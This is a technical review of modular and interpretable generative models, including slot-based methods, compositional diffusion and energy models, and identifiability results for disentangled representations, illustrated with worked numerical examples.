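The identity modules learned to represent shapes without any shape labels, even though the Shapes3D pictures also vary in five other ways. But one module handled every cylinder, 40% of the capsules and 28% of the cubes. Damirchi and colleagues attribute this overlap to the compositional modules, which were changing the shape as well as the other factors. They then added a classifier that had to predict the shape from the identity matrix, and a penalty when the compositional modules changed the shape. After that, a single module handled 94% of the cubes, and others handled all the cylinders, 88% of the spheres and 78% of the capsules. The classifier needs shape labels, so the architecture did not find this cleaner division by itself.

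One reply to the objection is to restrict where each part of the latent vector enters the decoder. In the design of Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2023), in *Structure by Architecture*, the decoder starts from a fixed grid of learned values and adds one latent variable at a time:

$$S_i = f_i(S_{i-1}, U_i)$$

$U_i$ is the latent variable and $S_i$ is the stack of channels after step $i$. A small network turns $U_i$ into a multiplier and an offset for each channel, and the decoder applies them at every position. The multipliers start at 1 and the offsets at 0, so no latent variable has any effect when training begins. The decoder may apply several convolutional layers before it uses the next latent variable.

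A variable that enters early passes through many more layers than one that enters late, so it can control complicated properties such as shape and camera angle. Late variables can control only simpler ones such as colour. This order appears without labels or a penalty on the latent variables. To generate new pictures, the program stores the latent vectors of 128 training pictures and builds a new vector by copying each variable from a randomly chosen stored vector.

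Leeb and colleagues tested the restriction by comparing their model with one that has the same layers but gives every layer the whole latent vector. On Shapes3D they measured disentanglement with the DCI score, which is near 1 when each latent variable helps to predict only one factor. With twelve latent variables, the restricted decoder scored 0.974 and the unrestricted one 0.299, about the same as an ordinary variational autoencoder (0.314). This is good evidence that the decoder's wiring can separate latent variables, though Shapes3D is a simple artificial dataset. On celebrity photographs, the restricted model achieved only a rough ordering, from pose and facial features to colours, and no single latent variable held a whole factor.

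The restriction doesn't fully answer the objection either. An early layer can't depend on a variable that enters later, but each layer's channels carry all the variables that have entered so far, and its units can mix them freely. A person can read the latent variables and the order in which they enter, but not what each layer does with them.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the models depend on the decoder to draw new objects. Leeb and colleagues trained their models on pictures without balls, then continued training on pictures that included them. Without updates to either the encoder or the decoder, the twelve-variable model's average reconstruction error on new pictures with balls was 13.21 thousandths. Updating only the encoder reduced it to 7.7 thousandths, and updating only the decoder reduced it to 0.42 thousandths. Even if a latent variable takes a new value for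 "ball", the model can't draw a ball until the decoder has learned how.

### One generator for each group of outputs

Designers can also split the decoder itself. Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, did this for data whose outputs fall into known groups, such as the joints of a body. Their oi-VAE has a separate generator network for each group $g$, and a matrix $W^{(g)}$ stands between the latent vector and that generator:

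$$x^{(g)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f^{(g)}(W^{(g)} z),\, D_g\big)$$

Here $f^{(g)}$ is the group's generator and $D_g$ is the noise. Each column of $W^{(g)}$ belongs to one latent variable. If the column is all zeros, that variable can't affect the group.

A sparsity prior produces these zeros by penalizing the length of every column. After each training step, the program shortens all the columns by a fixed amount. If the amount is 0.1, a column (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.24, 0.32), while a column (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, becomes zero. A connection remains only if it improves the fit enough for training to offset the shortening. Large weights in the generators could magnify tiny columns and so get around the penalty, so a second prior keeps those weights small.

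The image test used simple pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, each with one bright row, and treated each row of pixels as a group. With eight latent variables, the model assigned exactly one to each row, and with sixteen it left the surplus ones unused. The main experiment used recordings of a person walking, with 59 joint angles from 29 joints. The built-in structure helped when training data were scarce. With sixteen latent variables and two training recordings, the oi-VAE's log-likelihood on a held-out walk was −188, compared with −251 for an ordinary variational autoencoder (higher is better). With ten recordings, the ordinary autoencoder did slightly better, at 114 compared with 108.

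The matrices show which latent variables affect which joints, without the need for an experiment, but they don't show what each variable does to those joints. Three of the sixteen variables had the same top three joints (the thorax, upper back and lower back) and can be distinguished only through the opaque generators. The groups also have to stay in the same place. This suits joints and brain regions, which Ainsworth and colleagues also studied, but not photographs, where the pixels that show a cube in one image can show the background in the next.

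### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, avoid this problem by letting one network decide which pixels belong to the object. It draws a mask, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. Another network fills the whole canvas with the object's texture, and another draws a background with no object. Each takes random numbers and a class label such as "ostrich". A formula with no learned weights then assembles the picture:

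$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

The mask is $m$, the texture $f$ and the background $b$, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

Suppose a pixel near the edge of a red cube on a grey background has a mask of 0.9, a texture of (200, 30, 30) and a background of (120, 120, 120), with colours given as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The red value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 120 = 192, and the green and blue values are both 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 39, so the pixel is (192, 39, 39). Changing the texture to a green of (30, 180, 60) gives (39, 174, 66). Keeping the red texture and changing the background to a blue of (20, 40, 220) gives (182, 31, 49), which is still red. At the centre of the cube, where the mask is 1, the new background has no effect. A person can predict all of this without looking inside any of the networks, so the last step of the computation has a faithful explanation.

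But the formula doesn't ensure that each network handles only its own factor. If the mask were 1 everywhere, the texture network could draw the entire picture. Sauer and Geiger prevent this with a separate training loss for each network. For photographs, all three networks start as copies of BigGAN, and the assembled picture has to match the one an unmodified BigGAN produces from the same random numbers and label.

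The mask network is trained using a detector that other researchers had built to find the most noticeable object in a picture. Penalties push each mask value towards 0 or 1 and stop the mask from covering everything or nothing. The texture network learns to imitate a grid of patches cut from the part of the picture where the mask values are highest, and this grid has no object outline. The background network learns to draw pictures in which the detector finds no object, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears during training.

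After training, each network can receive a different label. One published image has the shape of a rabbit, the texture of a cabbage and a valley in the background. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allow a billion such combinations.

Sauer and Geiger removed the losses one at a time to see what each contributes. They measured the Inception Score, which is higher when the images are varied and a classifier recognises them confidently. BigGAN scored 202.9 and the full modular model 130.2. The highest-scoring versions of the model were no longer modular. Without the texture loss, the score rose to 198.4, but the average mask value rose to 0.9, which means that the texture network was generating nearly the whole image. Without the background loss, the score was 195.6 and the average mask value was 0.1, so the background network was generating most of the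 image.

The Inception Score can't assess a cabbage-textured rabbit, so Sauer and Geiger's main numerical test was indirect. They trained classifiers on recombined pictures and checked whether the classifiers relied on shape. In one set of handwritten digits, colour indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 35.9% with the original pictures alone and 95.1% with recombined ones added. On a harder set with textured digits and backgrounds, it rose from 10.1%, about chance, to 85.7%. Adding ordinary generated pictures instead gave only 10.4%, so the gain came from recombination. The classifiers could hardly have learned to rely on shape if the drawn shapes hadn't followed the shape label.

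Results on photographs were more modest. Classifiers normally do worse on objects pasted onto random backgrounds than on objects pasted onto backgrounds typical of their class. Training on the recombined pictures reduced this gap from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 95.6% to 94.2%. The separation also failed visibly in some cases. The texture for a small bird high in the sky could contain a lot of sky, and a dog's snout could remain in the background.

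Each subnetwork is still large and isn't divided into modules. The split into subnetworks explains why the cube kept its outline when the background changed, but not how the mask network drew that outline. The formula also computes each pixel from only the mask, texture and background at that pixel, so a cube can't cast a matching shadow on a new background.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the design doesn't work when the number of factors is unknown, and Sauer and Geiger themselves say they assume a known causal structure. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) objects that using BigGAN makes the design computationally demanding. That seems only partly right. Sauer and Geiger trained their model in 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, but only because others had already trained BigGAN, which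 took up to 48 hours on 512 specialised processor cores. Like BigGAN, the design predates the shift to diffusion models.

### One slot for each object

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for pictures of several objects, such as cubes and balls, which don't have just one mask, one texture and one background. The model gives each object its own vector, called a slot. All slots have the same format, and any slot can hold any object.

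An encoder first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The slots start as random draws from one shared distribution. The program then computes a score $M_{ij}$ for how well location $i$ matches slot $j$, and converts the scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares at each location add up to 1 and the slots compete for that location. Suppose a location on the cube scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A gets a share of 0.88 and slot B gets 0.12. If slot A's score rises to 3, its share rises to 0.95 and slot B's falls to 0.05, although slot B's score hasn't changed. Most attention mechanisms instead make the shares sum to 1 over the locations, so every slot could concentrate on the cube and none on the ball.

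Each slot then averages the features of all locations, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses the average to update the slot. After three rounds, each slot usually represents one object.

The decoder processes one slot at a time, with the same weights for every slot. For each pixel it returns a colour and a mask score. The program converts the mask scores into weights that sum to 1 across the slots, and adds up the weighted colours:

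$$x = \sum_{k} m_k \odot x_k$$

With two slots this is the same sum as Sauer and Geiger's formula, although here one network draws both the colours and the masks.

Replacing the cube's slot with one that holds a ball from another picture makes the decoder draw the ball, while the colours and mask scores for every other slot stay exactly the same. Only the other slots' final weights change, because all the weights have to sum to 1. The background's slot now gets most of the weight at pixels that the cube covered and the ball doesn't. That patch may look wrong, because the background slot's weight there was close to zero during training, so training did little to correct what it drew behind the cube. Locatello and colleagues found that their model usually spread a uniform background over all the slots, in which case a swap also brings in some of the other picture's background.

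The mixing objection doesn't apply to this design, even though the slots share a decoder. They share its weights but not its activations, so no hidden unit in the decoder combines two objects, and only the masked sum brings them together. Section 5 covers proofs that, under certain assumptions, a decoder with this kind of structure determines the factors.

The main test measured how well the masks matched the true objects in computer-drawn scenes. It used the adjusted Rand index, excluding the background, which is 0 for random grouping and 100 for a perfect match. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, Slot Attention scored 98.8. An otherwise similar model that computed the slots with an ordinary network, without competition, scored 60.4. An earlier object-based model, IODINE, also scored 98.8, but it took about seven days to train on eight processors, compared with 24 hours for Slot Attention.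 On another dataset, one of five Slot Attention training runs failed, dividing the pictures into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average.

A slot holds one object rather than one factor. Its mask shows which object that is, but the object's shape, colour and position are all in the same vector, and the design doesn't assign them to separate entries. The order of the slots is also random, so slot 3 may hold a cube in one picture and the background in the next.

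### Slots in diffusion models

Decoders that add up masked pictures work well on simple artificial scenes but poorly on real photographs, according to Akan and Yemez (2025), in *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation*. Researchers have therefore replaced them with diffusion models, which take the slots as input much as an image generator takes a text prompt. Some earlier systems passed the slots through a pretrained model's text-processing layers, which were trained for a different kind of input. SlotDiffusion avoided this mismatch by training a new diffusion model for each dataset, but it lost the abilities of a large pretrained model.

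Akan and Yemez extend a pretrained model, Stable Diffusion, with layers that take slots as input, and train only these layers and the slot mechanism. The original text layers receive a "register", a single vector that stores information about the whole scene, so that the slots can mainly represent objects. An extra loss encourages the new layers to use each slot in the part of the picture it came from. Akan and Yemez say their method is the first to successfully recombine objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

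The mixing objection also applies to these systems. A diffusion model's layers take in all the slots and pass information between distant parts of the picture at every denoising step, and there is no masked sum at the end. This mixing probably helps with shadows and reflections, which a masked sum can't adapt to a new scene. But nothing guarantees that swapping a slot will leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

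Slots can also become entangled before they reach the decoder. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to reusing objects in new combinations and, among other remedies, adds register slots to absorb shared and background information so that the object slots don't have to carry it. These registers are the same for every picture. Akan and Yemez's register can instead be the average of all the slots, in which case it changes when someone edits a picture by swapping a slot, and that change can affect the whole scene. Constant registers prevent this, but they don't stop the diffusion model itself from mixing the slots. The information in a register is also part of the residual, since no object's slot accounts for it.

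### Are slots still the best way to separate objects?

Slot methods apparently aren't needed for finding objects in pictures. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with segmentation models, which are networks trained on images with object masks to outline whatever is in a picture. The comparison used two sets of artificial scenes built from scanned objects: MOVi-C, with 3 to 10 objects per scene, and MOVi-E, with 11 to 23. In the table, "grouping" is the adjusted Rand index without the background, and "overlap" is how closely the masks fit. Higher is better for both.

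| Method | MOVi-C grouping | MOVi-C overlap | MOVi-E grouping | MOVi-E overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Unlike the segmentation models, FT-DINOSAUR had even trained on scenes from these datasets. On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, the segmentation models' masks fit more than twice as well as those of the best slot method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because slot methods learn to separate objects without example masks. But good segmentation models already exist for ordinary photographs, so learning without masks matters little there.

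Rubinstein and colleagues also question the purpose of slots. They found a consistent lack of evidence that object-based methods learn from fewer examples or help to identify causal mechanisms. In their test, they cut out objects and classified each one separately to keep misleading backgrounds from affecting the result. On a difficult set of pictures, accuracy was 78.5% with masks from HQES and 71.5% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR. Choosing which cut-out objects mattered was still a problem.

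Recent work helps explain why slots fall behind. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) removes every learned part of Slot Attention and keeps only the competition, which is closely related to soft k-means, a standard clustering method. This stripped-down version came close to the original in segmentation and reconstruction on Pascal VOC, a set of real photographs. Much of the grouping step therefore has a simple explanation, which is rare in these systems. The result also means the slots depend heavily on the features they group. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, argue that existing methods group areas by colour and texture and miss higher-level meaning. Such a method could easily split a red-and-white ball in two.

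Researchers have responded by giving slots better features. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), which uses slots in world models (models that predict how a scene will change), describes recent systems that group features from large pretrained vision networks such as DINO. A segmentation model can't simply replace slots in a generator, because it finds the cube without being able to draw it. An engineer could encode each segmented object separately and give the generator those encodings instead of slots. The inputs would be more cleanly separated, but a diffusion model could still mix them while generating the image.

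## What happens when separate generative models are combined into one?

Designers can keep factors from mixing inside one network by giving each factor its own generative model and combining only the models' probabilities. In *Compositional Generative Modeling*, Du and Kaelbling (2024) argue that researchers should build large generative systems this way instead of training ever larger monolithic models.

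A model of a few variables should need less data than a model of everything. The combined model can also cover combinations missing from the training data, as long as each smaller model was trained on its own part. Engineers can assemble a model for a new task without further training. For example, one model learns which routes through a maze are possible, and a second function is high only for routes with a chosen start and goal. Their product is high only for possible routes from that start to that goal, and a new goal requires changing only the second function. Different institutions could build the parts. Du and Kaelbling write that each part would be "significantly easier to understand and monitor" than one large model.

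### Multiplying probabilities and adding energies

Suppose engineers train one model on pictures labelled "red" and another on pictures labelled "cube". The four possible pictures are equally common, and each label is wrong for one picture in ten. The two models then give these probabilities:

| Picture | "Red" model | "Cube" model | Product | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 |
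| Red ball | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Blue cube | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Blue ball | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.25, so dividing each by 0.25 turns them into probabilities. Only the red cube has a high probability under both models, so multiplication works like "and". Averaging the two models works like "or" and gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05.

An energy-based model returns a number $E(x)$, called the energy, and the probability of a picture is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. Multiplying probabilities therefore means adding energies:

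$$e^{-E_1(x)} \, e^{-E_2(x)} = e^{-(E_1(x) + E_2(x))}$$

A probability of 0.45 corresponds to an energy of about 0.8, and 0.05 to about 3.0. The red cube's total energy is 1.6, the red ball's 3.8 and the blue ball's 6.0. Each increase of 2.2 in energy makes a picture nine times less likely.

Diffusion models use the score, the slope of the log-probability, which gives the change to each pixel that would make a picture more probable. When probabilities are multiplied, their scores add. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that scores are therefore enough to combine models with "and", which multiplies their probabilities, but not with "or", which averages them and so requires the probabilities themselves.

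Language models are harder to combine by multiplying their probabilities because they produce one word at a time. Suppose two models each start with "red" or "blue" equally often. After "red", one always continues with "cube" and the other with "ball", but after "blue" both always continue with "cube". The only sentence both allow is "blue cube". A program that multiplies the probabilities word by word still picks "red" half the time, and then no second word is possible. To avoid this, it would have to consider every possible continuation before choosing the first word.

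### What does the product assume?

If "red" and "cube" are labels $c_1$ and $c_2$ on the same collection of pictures, the distribution of pictures with both labels is

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\,p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

The first step assumes that the two labels are independent once the picture is known, and the second applies Bayes' rule. The correct formula therefore divides by $p(x)$, the unconditional distribution. Dividing by $p(x)$ makes no difference in the table, because all four pictures have the same unconditional probability.

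Now suppose that balls are nine times as common as cubes, with the same rate of wrong labels. The "red" model gives the four pictures probabilities of 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09. The "cube" model gives each of them 0.25, because the few mislabelled balls are as numerous as the correctly labelled cubes. The plain product makes a red ball 81% likely because it counts the frequency of balls twice. Dividing by $p(x)$ corrects this, giving 45% for a red cube and 45% for a red ball.

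Du and Kaelbling's formula for a picture described by several sentences omits the division, although Du and colleagues included it a year earlier when they combined models of cubes in different positions. The maze example doesn't need the division because its second function already serves as $p(c_2 \mid x)$.

Even with the division, the product can't give a positive probability to anything that one of the models rules out. Suppose one model always draws a single object at the lower left and the other always draws one at the upper right. Both rule out pictures with two objects, so the formula can't produce the picture the designer wants. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, replace the unconditional distribution with a model of the empty background, $p_b$, and add up the scores like this:

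$$\nabla \log p_b(x) + \sum_i \big(\nabla \log p_i(x) - \nabla \log p_b(x)\big)$$

Each model now contributes only its difference from the empty background, which is close to zero except around its own object. Bradley and colleagues prove that this method is exact when each model changes a separate set of pixels, independently of the rest, and otherwise matches the background. In their experiments, the combined model placed several objects correctly but got worse as they added more, probably because objects overlap and cast shadows on each other. When they divided by the unconditional distribution instead, the combined model often drew no objects.

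The separate sets can also consist of hidden features, such as style and content, instead of pixels. This helps explain why "photo of a dog" combines well with "photo, with red hat" but gives strange results with "photo of a horse", since the dog and horse prompts both determine the subject.

### Why adding scores doesn't sample the product

A diffusion model learns a different score for each noise level. To sample from the product of two models' distributions, a diffusion sampler needs the scores of that product after noise has been added to it. Adding the two models' scores instead gives the score of the product of two noisy distributions, which generally differs from the noisy version of the product.

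The product of two bell curves centred on zero, each with variance 1, is a bell curve with variance 0.5. Adding noise with variance 1 raises the variance to 1.5. If the noise is added to each curve before they are multiplied, each has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. The summed scores are those of this narrower curve, so they pull the sample towards zero too strongly at this noise level. The two calculations agree once the noise reaches zero, but by then the program has followed the wrong scores through all the earlier steps.

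The final error can be large. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) derive the result for bell curves combined with weights that sum to 1. When the variances are 0.1 and 10 and each weight is one half, the correct variance is about 0.2, but ordinary denoising with summed scores gives 1.

Du and colleagues correct this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making many small random moves. At every noise level, the summed scores are the exact scores of some distribution, and at zero noise that distribution is the product. The program takes several steps at each noise level before lowering the noise. Each step moves the sample along the summed scores and adds a little randomness, so that over several steps the sample comes to follow that level's distribution. A simple version runs the usual denoising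 step several times at each level.

One test of this used pictures of simple objects. Each request specified one to five positions, and a picture counted as correct if every object was in the right place. The best sampler also used energies to accept or reject each move. Compared with ordinary denoising on the same network, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 91.6% for one position and from 51.0% to 72.7% for five. A request for one position involves no combining, so much of the gain comes from better sampling in general. Accuracy still fell by about 19 points between one position and five, compared with 20 points for ordinary denoising. The better samplers can take five times as long, and having the network output energies doubles the memory and computation.

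### Errors that better sampling can't fix

Du and colleagues concluded that the sampler rather than the model caused the failures, but more recent results show that this is only part of the explanation. Bradley and colleagues found that a model of yellow objects combined successfully with models of blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with models of red, green, brown or grey ones. More sophisticated samplers didn't help, even though Bradley and colleagues' theory implies that the correct product exists for every pair. The theory also suggests that sampling is hard because a product can change abruptly between noise levels even when each model changes smoothly.

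The trained models may also violate the independence assumption. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits and used classifiers to check whether the generated images had the requested digit and colour. When every combination was equally common in training, adding the separate scores for digit and colour succeeded 98.15% of the time. This fell to 86.10% when some combinations were rarer than others, although requesting both properties at once from the same model still succeeded 99.98% of the time. When training left out some combinations, adding the separate scores succeeded only 7.40% of the time, and requesting both properties at once succeeded 33.14% of the time.

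*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) explains why. Standard training fits the "red" distribution to the red pictures in the data. If most red objects in training are cubes, the model learns that red objects are usually cubes. The model is labeled only "red" but also contains information about shape, which is a form of leakage. Gaudi and colleagues add a training penalty for dependence between the properties and report much more accurate combinations. Their model is a single network, so separate models aren't necessary to enforce the independence that the product requires.

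Soiffer and colleagues compared errors in the learned scores with errors from sampling. They trained models on two-dimensional clouds of points, one stretched horizontally and one vertically, and on a round base cloud to divide by. By changing the size of the base cloud, they placed the target either inside the region with plenty of training data or mostly outside it. They then applied Feynman–Kac correction, which runs several samples (particles) in parallel and repeatedly replaces those that fit the product badly with copies of those that fit it well. The table shows the distance from the correct distribution (lower is better).

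| Target and scores | 1 particle (no correction) | 16 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range, learned scores | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Inside the training range, exact scores | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| Outside the training range, learned scores | 0.85 | 2.01 |
| Outside the training range, exact scores | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The correction works when the scores are exact. Outside the training range, learned scores are inaccurate, and the correction more than doubles the error because it uses those scores to decide which particles to keep.

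The same problem appeared in realistic pictures of rooms. When rooms with both a couch and a coffee table were rare in training, the combined model's samples never showed the two together, with or without the correction. Couches and paintings sometimes appeared together, probably because they occupy different parts of the picture. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no sampling method can efficiently solve such cases for standard diffusion models, though models trained specifically for composition might do better.

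This weakens a central part of Du and Kaelbling's case, since producing unseen combinations was a main reason to build from parts. Soiffer and colleagues also found that score errors were worse when they trained a separate model for each condition than when one network learned all the conditions. They suggest that sharing weights keeps the learned scores more compatible.

Even accurate models may need different weights. Du and Kaelbling list choosing these weights as an open problem, along with automatically finding the right structure for combining models. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that models are rarely equally reliable, and that several existing methods give each model one weight for the whole sample. A single weight can't account for one model being more reliable in the sky and another in the foreground.

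### Can the parts be discovered from mixed data?

Designers don't always know the parts in advance. Du and Kaelbling describe models that learn them from unlabelled pictures by maximising the probability of each picture under a product:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_i p\big(x \mid \mathrm{Enc}_i(x)\big)$$

An encoder computes a short code $\mathrm{Enc}_i(x)$ for each part, and each code determines one distribution in the product. Because the codes are short, no single one can easily describe the whole picture, which encourages different codes to capture different information. Some parts came to represent single objects and others lighting. Unlike the object slots of Section 3, each part acts on the whole picture. Multiplying parts from a model trained on cubes and balls with parts from one trained on trucks and boots could produce scenes with objects from both.

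*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) looks for concepts in a diffusion model that has already been trained. Its method follows the unconditional score to peaks of the learned distribution, treats each peak as a concept prototype and multiplies simple bell curves centered on the prototypes. The method needs no labels or list of concepts, so it doesn't name the concepts it finds. A person looking at a prototype of a red cube can't tell from that image alone whether it represents "red", "cube" or both.

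Du and Kaelbling acknowledge that these discovery methods assume independent parts. If red objects are usually cubes in the data, the methods can easily find one "red cube" part instead of separate parts for colour and shape.

In *Composition and Decomposition of GANs* (Harn, Chen and Jojic, 2019), separate generators produce components such as a digit and a background, a composition function merges them, and a decomposition function splits the result again. The paper proves conditions under which a missing component can be recovered. Its first theorem assumes that the components are independent and have finitely many possible values, and that one component's distribution and the composition function are known.

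Suppose the unknown component is a black or white background, and the known component inverts it 30% of the time. A white background then gives a white result 70% of the time, and a black one gives a white result 30% of the time. If $w$ is the share of white backgrounds, the share of white results is $0.3 + 0.4w$. So if 58% of the results are white, 70% of the backgrounds were white. But if the known component inverts the background half of the time, 50% of the results are white whatever $w$ is, so $w$ cannot be recovered from them.

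The general condition uses a table of probabilities with one column for each value of the unknown component and one row for each possible result. No column may be a weighted sum of the others. If this holds, a generator whose merged results match the data must have learned the correct distribution for the unknown component. The second theorem covers decomposition. If every pair of components gives a different result, a decomposition function that makes no reconstruction errors must be the inverse of the composition function.

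Neither theorem covers learning all the components at once, and the experiments show why. When Harn and colleagues supplied only the composition function, one generator could learn to draw the entire picture. When they supplied both generators and trained the two functions, the decomposition function inverted the background's brightness and the composition function inverted it back, so the final pictures were correct even though the separated backgrounds were not.

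The method worked well on simple images when one component was already known. Harn and colleagues started with a generator for the digit 1, learned a background generator from pictures containing 1s, then used that to learn a generator for 2s. They used adversarial networks, which predate the move to diffusion models, but the recovery theorem depends on matching distributions, not on the type of generator.

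### Are the small models easier to understand?

Du and Kaelbling compare models on accuracy, training data and training time. They don't measure whether smaller models are easier to understand or monitor, and they don't ask anyone to explain a model or predict its behaviour.

Many of their examples don't use small models either. In the cube experiments, one network supplies the score for every position. Their language example combines five instances of GPT-3.5, which together scored 58% on a mathematics test, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete. Running five copies of a large network also doesn't make any of them easier to interpret. Their robot planner joins a language model, a video model and an action model. People can read the written plan and watch the planned video, which should help with monitoring, but the networks that produce them remain opaque.

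The product makes the last step, combining the models' outputs, easier to explain. In the table above, the red ball is unlikely because the "cube" model gives it an energy of 3.0, while the "red" model gives it 0.8. With diffusion models, an engineer can record how much each model's score changes the picture at every step. Like the masking formula in Section 3, these energies and scores show how the outputs combine, but not how a network computed an energy of 3.0.

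Understanding each model separately may not be enough to predict how the combination will behave. Suppose one model gives red, purple and blue objects probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 makes purple 67% likely, although it is neither model's most likely colour. The rescaling is easy for three colours, but for pictures it requires a sum over every possible picture, which is hard to calculate, and approximate sampling adds further errors. In Bradley and colleagues' experiment, each model reliably drew one object but the combination often drew none, a failure that monitoring the models one at a time would not have revealed.

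A learned composition function is even harder to predict. Harn and colleagues trained one to turn two sentences from restaurant and shop reviews into a coherent pair. When one component produced a sentence praising a green curry and the other sentence was about an owner answering an enquiry, the function replaced them with general praise for the food and a description of the owner as friendly, removing the curry.

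## Can training data alone settle what each module means?

In any generative model, the latent variables can mix several factors, and the decoder can undo the mixing before it draws anything. For example, Harn and colleagues' model inverted backgrounds and then inverted them back. The training data contain only finished pictures, so they can't show whether a model's latent variables are mixed.

A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix its latent variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. A model can generate excellent pictures without being identifiable. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish generation, which requires only the right distribution over pictures, from understanding, which requires the right latent variables. They observe that generation has progressed remarkably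 without understanding. More pictures of the same kind can't make a model identifiable if its decoder can be any function. Researchers have to add another kind of data or restrict the model.

### A rotation that the data can't detect

Suppose the object's size $s$ and colour $c$ each follow a standard bell curve, independently of each other. A second model uses these latent variables instead:

$$u = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

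This turns the axes by 45 degrees. The second model's decoder turns them back, using $s = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, and then does exactly what the first model's decoder does. An object with size 1 and colour 1 has $u \approx 1.41$ and $v = 0$, and both models produce the same image of it.

The two models also produce each picture equally often. Points drawn from two independent standard bell curves form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so $u$ and $v$ also follow independent standard bell curves. But raising $u$ by 1 raises both the size and the colour by 0.71. If the encoder's spreads are all equal, the beta-VAE's penalty is also the same for both models, because it then depends only on the sum of the squared means, which is 2 for both (1, 1) and (1.41, 0).

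If the decoder only scales and adds the latent variables, the problem disappears when size and colour are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The possible pairs then fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand tip, $u$ is 1.41 and $v$ has to be 0, so the new variables are no longer independent and a test for independence would reject them. Moran and Aragam cite the classical theorem that, for any such decoder, independent latent variables can be recovered, up to order and scale, if they don't follow bell curves. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which can bend the axes as well as rotate them.

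### The impossibility theorem

Francesco Locatello, who also worked on Slot Attention, had earlier shown with other colleagues how to use that freedom. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, assume at least two latent variables with a joint density that is the product of their separate densities, which means that they are independent. They prove that there are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with these two properties:

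$$P(z \le t) = P(f(z) \le t) \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ (almost everywhere)}$$

The first property means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. The second means that every new variable depends on every old one.

The proof constructs $f$ by replacing each variable with its percentile, converting the percentile to a position on a bell curve, rotating, and then reversing the first two steps. Suppose size and colour are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an object has size 0.84 and colour 0.5. These values correspond to 1 and 0 on the bell curve. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. If only the size changes, falling to 0.5, both new variables move to 0.5. The new variables are still independent and evenly spread, but each mixes size and colour.

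Suppose a training method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of the first model's factors. A second model, with latent variables $f(z)$, produces the same pictures. The method would find the same representation for both models, and this representation must be entangled for the second.

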